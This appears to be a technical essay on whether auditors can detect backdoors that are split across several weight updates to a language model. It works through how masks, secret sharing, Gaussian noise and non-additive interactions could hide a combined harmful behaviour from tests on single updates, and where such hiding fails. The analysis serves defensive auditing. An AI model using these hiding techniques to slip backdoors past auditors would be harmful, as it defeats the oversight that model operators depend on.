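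The privacy guarantee rules out audits of single updates. If the updates in the Covenant-72B training run had been masked, the validator's test of a single update would have measured a random network. Malicious participants wouldn't need to divide the payload, because one of them could put all of it into a single update and the masks would hide it. The server can still examine the total and the resulting model.

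Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that their protocol doesn't check the updates. They expected the server to notice an obviously malformed total and repeat the round with other participants, but not to notice a participant who submits double the true values. Participants could prove that their entries lie in the correct range, but even one such proof would have required more resources than the entire protocol, using the best technique the researchers knew.

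### Proofs about updates nobody can read

Later work made such proofs practical. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) explains that secure aggregation usually protects confidentiality, while zero-knowledge proofs restrict what participants can submit. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement about hidden numbers is true without learning anything else about them.

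The statement is usually a limit on size. In *RoFL* (2021), participants first submit a commitment to each entry of the update. A commitment hides the number and prevents its owner from changing it later, but the verifier can still add up committed numbers without seeing them. The participants then prove that every entry lies in the permitted range. A technique called Bulletproofs merges these proofs into one, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. For about a million entries and a 16-bit range, the formula in *RoFL* gives a proof of 52 group elements, the basic units of this kind of cryptography. Each entry still needs its own commitment.

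Enforcing a limit on the norm requires a proof about the sum of the squared entries. *RoFL* combines this with a range proof for each entry, because the sum of squares can wrap around and make a large update look small. For example, 16 squared is 256, which wraps to 0 modulo 256, so an update full of 16s would appear to have norm zero. Real systems use far larger moduli, but large enough entries still make the sum wrap.

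Range limits also rule out the perfect scheme for the updates beneath the masks, because additive shares must be able to take every value from 0 to 255, or −128 to 127 if the upper half stands for negative numbers. If the permitted range is −8 to 8, a uniformly random entry falls within it with probability 17/256. The probability that all entries do is about 3 in 10,000 for three entries and practically zero for a million.

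Recent systems perform these checks in several ways. In *NOMAI* (2026), committees hold each participant's update in secret-shared form and jointly test a condition, such as a norm limit, before adding the update to the total. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has participants rescale their updates to a standard length and prove that the norm matches that length within a tolerance for rounding. Ma and colleagues combine size limits with protection against participants who disrupt the protocol. Their system takes three rounds of communication, compared with 9 to 13 for an earlier system with 1,000 participants, but each participant does about 1.6 times as much computing as in that system. Each additional participant adds a few milliseconds to the server's computing time.

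Comparing hidden updates with one another is slower. *PRoVeFL* (2026) applies outlier filters to encrypted updates. A participant spends only 0.18 seconds when two servers share the work. On the servers, a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging, takes 14 seconds of encrypted computation for 50 participants and 161 seconds for 100, though adding servers speeds it up considerably. Krum, which filters updates by the distances between all pairs, takes more than 100 seconds for 100 participants.

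Generating the masks takes little time by comparison. In *SecFD-FL* (2026), a forecasting system for electric vehicle charging, generating a mask for 46,860 weights takes 10.4 milliseconds. At the same rate, a model with eight billion weights would need about half an hour per round on such a processor. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) lets participants confirm that the server added correctly, which takes each of them about 18 milliseconds for 20,000 weights. That check protects participants against a dishonest server but not against a harmful update.

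Ma and colleagues note that malicious participants can still misreport their updates within the permitted range. This leaves a lot of room for hidden behaviour, because a limit that admits all four of the sound adapters that Aharon and colleagues measured also admits any payload of norm 16. The proofs show that an update is small enough, but none of the size limits test what the update makes the model do.

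### Adding outputs instead of weights

Secret sharing can also divide a behaviour directly, without going through weights. In 2015 Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai, in *Function Secret Sharing*, asked how to split a function f into functions f₁ and f₂ such that

f(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x)

for every input x, while neither piece reveals f. With more pieces, every strict subset must hide it. Their simplest case is a point function, which is zero on all inputs except one. This is a backdoor in miniature, with the special input as its trigger. With four possible inputs and arithmetic modulo 256, the pieces might be:

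| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 14 | 201 | 200 | 90 |
| f₂ | 242 | 55 | 93 | 166 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 37 | 0 |

Each column is an additive sharing of one output, so the hiding is perfect. But the table needs an entry for every input, or about 4.3 billion entries for 32-bit inputs. Boyle and colleagues state that no perfectly hiding scheme can do better, even for very simple classes of functions. Computational hiding allows much shorter descriptions, called keys. For point functions split into two pieces, key length grows in proportion to input length, and the construction needs only a pseudorandom generator. Splitting an arbitrary efficient function took a much stronger tool, program obfuscation, and the same work gives evidence that weak assumptions are not enough.

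*AriaNN* (Ryffel, Tholoniat and colleagues, 2020) uses function secret sharing to run neural networks on private data. Unlike ordinary secret sharing, which applies a public function to hidden data, function secret sharing applies a hidden function to a public input. With 32-bit numbers and the usual security setting, the paper's formula gives keys of roughly 6,100 bits for the comparisons a network uses to replace negative values with zero. *Publicly Verifiable Private Information Retrieval Protocols Based on Function Secret Sharing* (Zhu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to private database search, splitting a query among k servers so that any k − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

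These pieces also have the drawback of looking random. Boyle and colleagues prove that for sufficiently rich classes of functions, including point functions, each piece must be a pseudorandom function, so no feasible test can tell its outputs from random ones. An inspector who runs one piece alone sees what looks like noise on every input, with or without the trigger.

Weight updates don't combine this way, because adding weights is the same as adding outputs only for linear functions. *Selective MPC* (Humphries, Veitch and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that if people who hold additive shares each apply a linear function to their own share, the results are shares of the answer. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, 37, which is split into the shares 200 and 93 modulo 256. On input 3, the shares give 600 and 279, or 88 and 23 modulo 256, and these add up to 111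 = 37 × 3. Now suppose the model also replaces negative results with zero, and 128 to 255 stand for negative numbers. On input 1, the share 200 counts as −56 and becomes 0, while 93 stays 93. The outputs add up to 93, but the combined weight gives 37. Real networks contain many such steps, so an inspector can't generally predict the composed model's output by adding the outputs of partial models.

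Adding weights has one advantage for the auditor, because it leaves the operator with a complete model that can be examined. It works like a trivial scheme that Boyle and colleagues consider, which splits the written description of a function f into shares and lets the recipient reassemble it. They dismiss the scheme because a single evaluation gives the recipient the entire function. If a service instead ran the pieces separately and added their outputs, nobody would need to assemble the composed model, and an auditor who saw only the combined answers would have no weights to read.

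## What changes when updates are added as ordinary numbers?

Software that merges updates into a model adds them without wrap-around, so 200 plus 93 is 293, not 37 as it would be modulo 256. A fixed payload then can't be hidden perfectly, and this can be proved using only averages.

### The average gives a fixed payload away

Take a single weight, and suppose the k updates always add up to v at that weight. However random the updates are, their averages also add up to v, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on one another. Now let the sources switch to another payload, v′. If hiding is perfect, every update keeps the distribution it had before, and with it the same average. The averages therefore still add up to v, but they must now also add up to v′. With E for the average,

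v = E[Δ₁] + … + E[Δₖ] = v′.

So the sources can't perfectly hide which of two different payloads they chose. This holds even against an inspector who never sees two updates together, because the argument uses only the distributions of single updates.

Sharing modulo 256 avoids this because the shares don't have a fixed sum as ordinary numbers. If the secret is 37, its two shares add up to 37 with probability 38/256 and to 293 with probability 218/256, so their sum averages 255. The average is the same for every secret because each share averages 127.5.

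The totals of honest updates vary, but the argument still applies. Perfect hiding requires each tampered update to have the same average as its honest counterpart, so the average total must also be the same. Tampering sources therefore can't add a fixed payload to what honest developers would have supplied. The average of any weighted sum of an update's entries, such as twice the first entry minus the third, must also match. Such a sum measures how far the update moves the model in one direction.

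### Infinite averages and infinite domains

The proof assumes that the averages are finite. This holds for stored weights because every number format has a largest finite value, such as 65,504 in 16-bit half precision, and an update containing infinity would break the model.

When updates don't have finite averages, inspecting them one at a time can fail to reveal their total, even if that total is fixed. *Centers of probability measures without the mean* (Puccetti, Rigo and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three numbers. Let N be 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its average is infinite, because each possible value contributes 1/2 to it. In one version, the three numbers are N, N and −2N, which add up to 0. In the other, a coin toss decides which of the first two numbers is 1 and which is 2N, and the third is −2N, so the total is 1.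 Each number has the same distribution in both versions. But an inspector who sees the first two together can tell the versions apart, because those two numbers are equal only in the first version.

If hiding has to work for every strict subset, the assumption about averages is unnecessary. Let S be the sum of all updates except the last. The last update is v minus S for one payload and v′ minus S for the other. Perfect hiding requires S and the last update each to have the same distribution for both payloads. Shifting S by v − v′ must then leave its distribution unchanged. On the number line, this is possible only if the shift is zero, because repeated nonzero shifts would give infinitely many separate intervals the same positive probability. Puccetti and colleagues use this reasoning for two variables. This reasoning fails on a clock face, where rotating a uniform distribution leaves it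 unchanged.

No perfect scheme exists if the secrets come from a countably infinite set and the shares come from a countable set. This rules out perfect schemes with countable shares for all whole numbers or all binary strings, even if the recovery rule isn't addition. To prove this for two shares, suppose the first share equals a with positive probability p, whatever the secret. For each secret, some set of second shares combines with a to give that secret. Perfect secrecy means each of these sets has probability at least p under every secret. The sets can't overlap, because two shares determine the secret, so infinitely many secrets would require an infinite total probability.

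Perfect schemes exist for secrets and shares that are real numbers. For example, one can map the number line into the interval from 0 to 1 and share the result using addition that wraps around at 1. *Infinite Probabilistic Secret Sharing* (2013) describes a scheme in which every share determines the secret, although any collection of shares is statistically independent of it. Such a scheme needs recovery functions so irregular that they violate measurability, a standard condition in probability theory. None of these schemes helps someone whose updates are combined by ordinary addition.

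### How much has to leak

The failure of perfect hiding leaves open whether the leak is large enough to matter. Suppose every update moves the model by between −B and B in some direction. If two distributions on this interval have total variation distance TV, their averages differ by at most 2B × TV, which is the effect of moving that much probability from one end to the other. The differences in the averages of the k updates have to add up to the gap between the payloads, so

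|v − v′| ≤ 2B(TV₁ + … + TVₖ).

At least one update therefore has a TV of |v − v′|/(2kB) or more. If there are two updates, B = 1 and the gap |v − v′| is 0.1, this minimum is 0.1/4 = 0.025, and the best test on that update is right at least 51.25% of the time.

A simple scheme leaks twice as much. For a total of 0, the first update is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the second is its negative. For a total of 0.1, the first is drawn uniformly between −0.9 and 1, which keeps the second within the limits too. The first update is then below −0.9 5% of the time when the total is 0 and never when it is 0.1, which gives a TV of 0.05. *Semi-Private Computation of Data Similarity with Applications to Data Valuation and Pricing* (2022) describes the same kind of leak. If the secret and both shares lie between −R and R, anyone who holds a positive share x knows that the secret is at least x − R.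 With R = 1, a share of 0.95 rules out every secret below −0.05.

The bound is only useful if B is realistic. With the largest half-precision number as B, the guaranteed TV in the example drops to about 4 in 10 million. *Composition of random functions and word reconstruction* (2026) points out that different averages guarantee very little unless something also limits extreme values. For example, a number that is always 0 has an average of 0, and a number that is 0 except for a one-in-a-million chance of being a million has an average of 1, but the TV between them is one in a million.

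Nishiyama (2022), in *Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance Given Means and Variances*, replaces the fixed limits with standard deviations, which measure how far a quantity typically strays from its average. If the averages differ by a and the standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, then

TV ≥ a²/((σ₁ + σ₂)² + a²).

No better bound is possible from averages and standard deviations alone. In the one-in-a-million example it gives exactly the true value.

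Rare, enormous values don't help the sources if the inspector can see all updates except one. Let S again be the sum of those updates, and let ε be the largest TV for any strict subset. By the shift argument, moving S by the gap between the payloads changes its distribution by a TV of at most 2ε, so m such moves change it by at most 2mε. Suppose S falls in a certain interval 90% of the time, and m moves shift that interval entirely off its old position. The TV between the old and new distributions is then at least 0.8, so m must be at least 0.4/ε. For ε = 0.01, any interval that contains S 90% of the time must be roughly 40 times as long as the gap. Whatever distribution the sources choose, the updates must vary far more than the payload.

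### Gaussian masks

No uniform distribution covers the whole number line, so secret-sharing schemes for real numbers usually draw their masks from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. This leaks a small amount of information but simplifies the arithmetic. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in the Analog Domain* (2020) adapts Shamir's secret-sharing scheme to real numbers, with secrecy that is "no longer perfect". In an experiment with four servers, a handwritten-digit classifier trained with this scheme was almost as accurate as one trained in the ordinary way. The accuracy of versions based on fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places, suddenly dropped to that of random guessing as the training set grew.

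An attacker can hide a payload of 1 in one weight by drawing a mask r from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, then using the updates r and 1 − r. Without a payload, the updates would be r and −r. The first update has the same distribution in both cases. The second is Gaussian with mean 1 if there is a payload and mean 0 if there isn't, so the best test is whether its value exceeds 0.5. The TV between these two distributions is the probability that a Gaussian value falls within 0.05 standard deviations of its mean, which is about 0.04, so the test is right 52% of the time. Dividing the payload evenly between the two updates lowers the TV to about 0.02 for each.

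*The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) bounds the total variation (TV) distance between two bell curves with the same standard deviation. If their centres are at most one standard deviation apart, the TV is between 0.2 and 0.5 times the gap between the centres divided by the standard deviation. Making the leak ten times smaller therefore requires a mask about ten times as large.

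Another way to measure the leak is in bits of information about the payload. Gundersen, Kuskonmaz and Wisniewski (2021), in *Secure PAC Bayesian Regression via Real Shamir Secret Sharing*, prove that a value with a Gaussian mask reveals at most

½ log₂(1 + σᵥ²/σ²)

bits, where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the payload and σ that of the mask. The leak is the entropy of the masked value minus the entropy of the mask. The masked value has variance σᵥ² + σ², the variance being the square of the standard deviation, and no distribution with a given variance has more entropy than the Gaussian. Inserting the Gaussian entropy for both terms gives the formula. Makkonen and Hollanti (2022), in *Analog Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication over Complex Numbers*, note that a payload which is itself Gaussian leaks exactly this amount.

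| Standard deviation of the mask | TV between payload 1 and none | Best test is right | Largest leak if σᵥ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 69.1% | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | 0.04 | 52.0% | 0.0072 bits |
| 100 | 0.004 | 50.2% | 0.000072 bits |

*Bounds on the Statistical Leakage-Resilience of Shamir's Secret Sharing* (Gupta and Mahdavifar, 2024) cites a theorem that the advantage of any test is at most the square root of twice the leak, where the leak is the maximum over all distributions of the secret. A payload that is either 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a mask with standard deviation 10 leaks at most 0.0018 bits. The theorem therefore limits the TV, which is the largest advantage any test can have, to at most 0.06. Its actual value is 0.04.

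All these figures are for one weight. Makkonen and Hollanti (2025), in *Analog Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication*, likewise define leakage as an average per entry, so a leak that looks negligible per entry can be large in total over millions of entries. If every weight has its own independent mask, an inspector who suspects a particular payload can combine evidence across all the weights, and the TV depends on the norm of the whole payload divided by σ. A payload of norm 1 thus needs a mask with a standard deviation of 10 at every weight to keep the TV at 0.04. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such a mask has a norm of about 40,960. The sound adapters that Aharon and colleagues measured had norms of at most 16.62, so even a crude size check would stop this update. Testing the base model with only this update added would amount to testing a random network.

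A mask that varies only in the payload's own direction can be much smaller, typically about ten times the size of the payload. But each update is then a large positive or negative multiple of the payload, so an inspector can read the payload's direction from the file. One of the two updates may well produce an exaggerated form of the behaviour by itself.

The natural variation in honest updates can also act as a mask. Suppose honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 in the payload's direction, and six independent sources each shift their updates by 0.1 in that direction. The TV between a shifted update and an honest one is only 0.04. The shifts add up to 0.6, but the sum of six honest updates already has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the composed models hardly differ from honest ones either. The sources would need masks that cancel in the sum to produce a reliable change.

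Under ordinary addition, such masks tolerate scaling better than modular shares do. If the operator adds both updates at half strength, the masks still cancel and half the payload remains. If the scaling factors differ, however, the masks don't fully cancel. With the first update at 90% and the second at full strength, the total is 0.9r + 1 − r = 1 − 0.1r. The leftover mask, 0.1r, has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the payload.

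### What the sources can still hide perfectly

The mean argument rules out a fixed change in the total, but not a change in how the updates depend on one another. Suppose three honest updates each move the model by +1 or −1 in some direction, independently and with even odds. Tampering sources could instead choose the signs so that their product is always +1. This is the earlier example of three bits with an even number of ones, with −1 in place of 1 and +1 in place of 0. Any two signs therefore still look independent, and no test on a strict subset can do better than guessing, but the totals are different:

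| Total | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signs | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Product always +1 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

The total averages 0 in both cases, as the mean argument requires. The variances are also equal, because the square of the total contains products of at most two signs, and each pair of signs has the same distribution in both cases. The cube is the first power whose average differs, because it contains the product of all three signs. It averages 6 instead of 0. In general, if k updates hide perfectly in every strict subset and the relevant averages are finite, the first k − 1 powers of the total have the same averages as for honest updates. This kind of hiding therefore restricts the total more as updates are added.

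A dependence of this kind is much less useful to the sources than a fixed payload. They can't fix the total at 3, because every update would then always be +1. If the behaviour appears only at a total of 3, keeping the product at +1 produces it in 25% of tampered models, compared with 12.5% of honest ones. If it appears at 1 and above, the sources do better to keep the product at −1, so that the total is always 1 or −3. The behaviour then occurs in 75% of tampered models and 50% of honest ones, and no threshold allows a larger difference. With the product always +1, a model that showed the behaviour at 3 and −1 but not at 1 and −3 would show it in all tampered cases and half of the honest ones. However, the behaviour would have to switch on and off as the total rose, much as it would with wrap-around arithmetic. Whether a network responds like this depends on how the updates interact inside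 it.

### Sparse and low-rank updates

Masks become harder to use when honest updates have a restricted form, such as being sparse (mostly zeros). Bitar, Egger and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity and Privacy in Secret Sharing*, prove that sparsity and perfect secrecy conflict even with wrap-around arithmetic. In their setting, where matrix entries are independent and each inspector sees one share, perfect secrecy requires a mask whose entries are uniformly random and independent of the secret. With 89 possible values, only about one in 89 entries of each share is zero, however sparse the secret is.

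Making the shares sparser requires a mask that depends on the secret, and the shares then leak information about it. Bitar and colleagues worked out how to choose the mask to minimize this leak. For a secret matrix with 95% zeros and two shares with 90% zeros, each share reveals 23.4% of the information in the secret if there are 89 possible values, and 19.9% if there are 5,081. With five shares, the figures rise to 28.4% and 20.7%. One of two shares can be perfectly secret if the other leaks, so an inspector who checks only one file might pick the one that reveals nothing.

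Counting non-zero entries gives a similar limit for ordinary addition. If the payload changes a weight, at least one of the k updates must be non-zero there, so at least one update has at least a 1/k chance of being non-zero there. If honest updates are non-zero at that weight with probability p, the TV for that update is at least 1/k − p. With two updates, and honest updates that change 10% of the weights, this bound is 0.4. Many adapters leave whole matrices unchanged, as Hu and colleagues' adapters for GPT-3 did. If all honest adapters leave a matrix unchanged, p is zero there, and any non-zero entry distinguishes the update from an honest one.

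A limit on rank has a different effect, because a low-rank mask may not cancel within the limit. Suppose updates can have rank 1 at most:

```
first update      payload      second update = payload − first update

   3   6           1   0             −2   −6
   1   2           0   0             −1   −2
```

The rows of the second update are not multiples of each other, so it has rank 2 and exceeds the limit. More generally, suppose two updates of rank exactly r add up to a rank-1 payload, the product of one column and one row. Each update must then contain the payload's column as a combination of its own columns, or the payload's row as a combination of its own rows. If honest adapters vary continuously in all directions, a rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has zero probability of containing a given column or row in this way. An inspector who suspects this payload can therefore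 detect it in a single update almost without error, apart from the effects of rounding.

With three or more updates, the inspector can test for a split payload without suspecting a particular one. Two unrelated rank-16 adapters for such a matrix almost always add up to a matrix of rank 32. If three adapters add up to a payload of rank 1, the sum of any two equals the payload minus the third, so it has rank at most 17. With six adapters, the sum of any five almost always has rank 80 if they are unrelated, but at most 17 if all six add up to a rank-1 payload. The test no longer works well if the updates also contain genuine improvements, because these raise the rank of the total.

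### Rounding

A mask also has to cancel in the computer's arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. Rounding error grows with the size of the number, so larger masks leak less but leave larger errors when they cancel. Makkonen and Hollanti observed this trade-off between security and accuracy in their schemes. For 32-bit numbers, the relative error of a single operation is at most about 6 in 100 million, which allows masks much larger than the payload.

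The 16-bit formats common for model weights leave much less room. In bfloat16, for example, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. A payload of norm 1, spread evenly over a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, changes each weight by about 0.00024. Where a mask entry is near 10, both updates are multiples of 0.0625, so their sum can't equal 0.00024. Rounding to the nearest number removes the payload from that weight. Rounding can also damage the base model if the operator adds the updates one after the other in this format. A base weight of 0.02 plus a mask of 10 rounds to 10, and subtracting the mask then leaves 0.

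If the mask is coarser than the payload, rounding can instead reveal the payload. Suppose the mask takes only multiples of 0.5 and the payload is 0.1. The second update then always differs from a multiple of 0.5 by 0.1, which never happens without the payload, so the TV is 1 however large the mask is. *Semi-Private Computation* gives a related example, in which two parties compute the correlation between their data and openly exchange their rounding errors to get an exact answer. If one party's data take only two values, the errors normally show which entries are equal. If the other party knows there are only two values, it can then usually work out both and recover the entire data set.

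## When do tests of single updates say anything about their sum?

The way updates interact inside the network determines how much a hidden dependence among them can change a model's behaviour. If they don't interact, testing them one at a time is enough.

### When score changes add up

Suppose an operator adds k updates to a base model, and the amount each update changes the behaviour score does not depend on which others are added. The total change is then the sum of the k separate changes. If this sum is at least τ, some update must contribute at least τ/k, because k smaller contributions would add up to less than τ. An auditor who rejects every update that changes the score by τ/k or more will therefore never approve k updates that together change it by τ or more. The auditor has to know how many updates the operator will combine, but not which ones.

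Dividing the limit on the total change by the number of updates, k, can change which updates pass. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PALETTE*, trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that let authorised professionals ask about one normally refused subject each. Ideally, such an adapter leaves the model's other refusals unchanged. The original model refused 99.3% of a set of general harmful requests. It refused 97.7% with the chemical security adapter, 95.4% with the biosecurity adapter and 85.2% with the cybersecurity adapter. If these changes added up, a model with all three would refuse about 80%, a drop of 19.6 percentage points. A limit of 15 points per adapter would let all three through. To keep the total drop below 15 points, an operator has to test each adapter against a limit of 5, and would reject the cybersecurity adapter.

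The rule is cautious, since it also rejects updates whose companions would have done little or pulled the other way. An auditor who has measured all k changes can add them up instead. Small thresholds also require more generated texts to test. With a thousand texts per model, the number Ilharco and colleagues used to measure toxicity, a score near 5% has a random error of about 0.7 percentage points. If τ is 6 points and k is 6, the threshold is 1 point, which is hard to distinguish from that error. To keep the error in proportion to the threshold, the auditor needs k² times as many texts per model, or 36 times as many when k is 6.

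Even if the effects of different updates add, doubling one update doesn't necessarily double its effect, so the auditor has to test each update at the scaling factor the operator will use.

### Interaction terms

The two-way interaction term measures how far a pair of updates departs from additivity:

I₁₂ = f(1,2) − f(1) − f(2) + f(0).

The last term is there because f(1) and f(2) each include the base score, so subtracting both removes it once too often. Here is an invented example:

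| Updates added to the base model | Behaviour score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| First only | 0.02 |
| Second only | 0.03 |
| Both, as additivity predicts | 0.05 |
| Both, as measured | 0.95 |

The interaction term I₁₂ is 0.95 − 0.02 − 0.03 + 0 = 0.90. With τ = 0.5, the threshold for each update is 0.25, and both pass easily. Measuring the single scores more precisely wouldn't reveal the interaction. Any composed score from 0 to 1 is compatible with single scores of 0.02 and 0.03, so I₁₂ could lie anywhere between −0.05 and 0.95.

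For three updates, the interaction term is what remains after accounting for every single update and every pair:

I₁₂₃ = f(1,2,3) − f(1,2) − f(1,3) − f(2,3) + f(1) + f(2) + f(3) − f(0).

This pattern, called inclusion-exclusion, continues for any k. A score gets a plus sign if an even number of updates is left out and a minus sign if the number is odd. Conversely, the composed score is the base score plus the k single changes plus the interaction terms of all pairs, triples and larger sets. If three updates do nothing alone or in pairs but produce a score of 0.9 together, then every two-way term is zero and the three-way term is 0.9.

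### What a perfectly hidden change has to be

Let P again be the joint distribution of honest updates and Q that of tampered ones, and suppose the two agree on every strict subset, as perfect hiding requires. Rearranging the definition of the k-way interaction term I gives

f(1,…,k) = I + (a signed sum of scores for strict subsets).

The score for a strict subset depends only on the updates in it, so it has the same average under P and Q. When one subtracts the average composed score under P from that under Q, all those scores cancel, and only the interaction term remains:

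average score under Q − average score under P = average I under Q − average I under P.

If I always lies between −η and η, the right-hand side is at most 2η. A perfectly hidden shift in the average score must therefore come entirely from a k-way interaction, however large the lower-order interactions are.

Any score that is a polynomial of degree less than k in the weights has no k-way interaction term, so perfect hiding leaves its average unchanged. This extends the earlier results about the averages of the total and its powers.

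If hiding is only statistical, the scores for strict subsets can differ a little too. For a score between 0 and 1, each non-empty strict subset adds at most ε to the difference, where ε is the largest total variation distance for any strict subset. With k updates, the bound becomes 2η + (2ᵏ − 2)ε. For six updates and ε = 0.001, the extra term is 0.062.

The bound of 2η can be reached, but the interaction term isn't always the best choice for η. *Sharp indistinguishability bounds from non-uniform approximations* describes an exact version for updates that each take one of two values. Look for the sum of functions of strict subsets that comes closest to f, and let η be its largest error. *Sharp indistinguishability bounds from non-uniform approximations* (2021) gives the underlying theorem, by which the largest hidden difference is exactly twice this error. Take the three updates with signs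 from the previous section, and a behaviour that needs all three to be +1. No strict subset produces it, so the interaction term is the whole score, η is 1, and the bound of 2 is useless. But the score can also be written as

(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)/8,

where each x is a sign. After multiplying this out, only x₁x₂x₃/8 involves all three. Leaving it out causes an error of 1/8, so the average score can shift by at most 1/4.

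The result is much less useful to an auditor who tests only single updates. If tampered updates match honest ones singly but not in pairs, every interaction term can contribute to the difference, and six updates have 57 such terms. The result also concerns averages over many draws from P and Q, so a particular set of honest updates could still interact badly.

### Limiting interactions by limiting size

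To use the bound, an auditor needs a value for η. One way to get it is through the smoothness of the score. The two-way interaction term equals

[f(1,2) − f(2)] − [f(1) − f(0)],

which is the effect of the first update when the second is present minus its effect when the second is absent. How fast this effect can change on the way from one situation to the other depends on the second derivatives of the score. If L is an upper limit on their size, in the sense of the largest stretching factor of the matrix of second derivatives, then

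|I₁₂| ≤ L‖Δ₁‖‖Δ₂‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the norm of an update. L has to hold at every point θ₀ + sΔ₁ + tΔ₂ with s and t between 0 and 1. For example, let the score be the product of two weights that both start at 0. One update raises the first weight to 3 and the other raises the second to 5. Each alone leaves the score at 0, and together they make it 15. Here L = 1, so the bound is exactly 15.

For k updates, the corresponding bound is a limit on the kth derivative times the product of all k norms. Halving every update cuts the bound for a pair to a quarter and the bound for a six-way interaction to 1/64. Besides stopping large payloads, size limits therefore restrict how strongly updates can interact, provided someone knows L. The largest sound adapter that Aharon and colleagues measured had a norm of 16.62. To guarantee that two of this size interact by at most 0.01, L must be no more than about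 0.000036. For two with norm 1.07, the smallest they measured, L can be as high as about 0.0087.

Nobody has a practical way to establish such values for a large language model. The usual method is to bound the effect of each layer and multiply the bounds. If each of 32 layers can at most double the length of a vector, the product is about 4.3 billion, although no real input may come close to doubling at every layer. Measuring second derivatives at sampled points gives more realistic numbers, but only a lower bound on L. A value that holds for ordinary questions may not hold for inputs containing a backdoor's trigger, which the auditor doesn't know. An auditor who has only the first update also needs a value that holds for every second update the operator might accept.

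In *HyperFix*, Kim and Wang (2026) use bounds of this type to analyse merging. They assume that the second and third derivatives of the training loss are bounded near the base model, and derive that the non-linear part of the loss's slope shrinks with the square of the updates' size. They say these assumptions aren't meant to describe deep networks globally. Some evidence suggests that realistic changes are large enough for curvature to matter. In *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026), Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata used first derivatives to predict how removing part of a weight matrix would affect a model's answers. In 24 trials, they predicted the direction of the effect correctly 92% of the time, but increasingly understated its size as the changes got larger.

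Some networks have no finite L. The ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so it has no second derivative at zero. Suppose a network outputs w₁ + w₂ − 1 if this is positive and 0 otherwise, and both weights start at 0. One update sets w₁ to 1 and the other sets w₂ to 1. Either update alone gives an output of 0, but both together give 1, so the interaction term is 1. The second derivatives are zero everywhere except on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, where they don't all exist. An auditor who measured them at random points would find L = 0 and wrongly conclude that the updates can't interact.

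A weaker bound survives. If the score changes by at most G per unit of distance in weight space, each bracket above is at most G‖Δ₁‖, and exchanging the updates gives the same with ‖Δ₂‖. So

|I₁₂| ≤ 2G × (the smaller of the two norms).

This bound shrinks in proportion to the updates' size rather than its square. Smooth activation functions make L finite again, but it may be too large to be useful. For example, rounding off a kink over a width of 0.001 produces a second derivative of about 1,000. Averaging the score over many inputs helps more, because their kinks lie in different places, but an average is a poor measure of behaviour on one rare trigger.

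### How nearly additive are real updates?

Without a proven bound, the auditor has to rely on measurements. Most published measurements are of how much accuracy a merged model keeps, which is only indirect evidence about interactions between updates.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) identified weight disentanglement as the property that lets people add updates successfully. When a model has this property, each update changes the model's output only on its own kind of input, such as traffic signs or satellite images, whatever other updates are present. Every interaction term is then zero, even if the network responds non-linearly to each update. In CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, the property held approximately near the base model, and the errors grew when scaling factors exceeded 1. Models with random weights didn't have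 the property, so it comes from pre-training rather than the architecture.

The same researchers also fine-tuned a linearised version of CLIP. Linearising replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the base weights, so each output becomes the base output plus a linear function of the weight change. The outputs of such a model are exactly additive. Kim and Wang repeated the comparison for every combination of eight image-recognition tasks, using the smallest of the three CLIP models. These are the shares of single-task accuracy that remained after adding the updates with a tuned scaling factor:

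| Updates added | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linearised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 81.7% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 77.0% | 85.7% |

The linearised model loses 14.3% of its accuracy with eight updates, although its outputs have no interaction terms. The updates still interfere because each shifts the outputs on the other tasks, and enough small shifts can change an answer. Interactions can therefore explain only part of the loss under ordinary fine-tuning. Larger models lose less accuracy with both kinds of update. With the largest CLIP model, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues kept 88.8% of the accuracy with eight ordinary updates and 93.5% with eight linearised ones.

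An operator could in principle run the linearised model and get exact additivity for any score that is linear in the outputs. But updates made for the ordinary network work badly in the linearised model, because they depend on the non-linear part of the network's response. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added eight ordinary updates to the linearised version of their smallest model, its average accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary network.

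Developers can also train updates to be more nearly additive. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty during linearised fine-tuning that discourages an update from affecting other tasks. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) reports less interference when developers change only the attention modules, which relate parts of the input to each other. An auditor can check from the update file that only attention modules changed, but has to trust the developer's claim that the penalty was used.

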